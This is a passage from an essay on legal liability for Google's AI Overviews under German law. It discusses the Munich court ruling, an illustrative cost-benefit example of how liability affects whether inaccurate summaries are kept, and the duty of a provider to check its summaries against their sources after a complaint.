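Techdirt worries that companies might withdraw generated answers because they cannot guarantee that the answers are correct. Google could switch off AI Overviews in Germany and still have a search engine, but a chatbot offers little besides generated answers, so the company behind it might leave the country. The German law firm Grünecker warns in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that broad liability would encourage companies to restrict content too much, and it prefers the Berlin court's approach.

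An example shows when this worry is justified. Suppose an Overview is worth 5 cents to its reader and earns Google 1 cent, while its errors cause 2 cents of harm on average to the people and companies it describes. The Overview does more good than harm, but if Google had to pay for all the harm, it would lose money on the Overview and drop it. If the harm were 8 cents instead, the Overview would do more harm than good, but without liability Google would keep showing it because others would bear the loss.

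The Munich ruling puts less pressure on Google than the example does. LG München I ordered Google to stop repeating particular claims. It left open whether a provider must check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Once someone complains, the provider may have to compare the text with its sources even if the violation is not obvious. Grünecker suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an Overview is. At the hearing, Google said that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that it had not substantiated this.

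If the ruling stands, the first Overviews to disappear would probably be those for searches that pair the name of a person or company with an accusation. Some of those Overviews contain useful warnings about real scams, which readers would lose if Google removed them all. Google could instead correct the mistakes and keep the warnings, as it did in its later texts about the publisher, which still warned about the dubious business.

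It is therefore reasonable to hold the provider responsible for claims that its own sources do not support, especially after a complaint. It is harder to say what a provider should owe readers when a summary is accurate but incomplete. Software can look for a sentence that supports a claim, but every summary leaves out most of its source, and which omissions matter depends on the reader.
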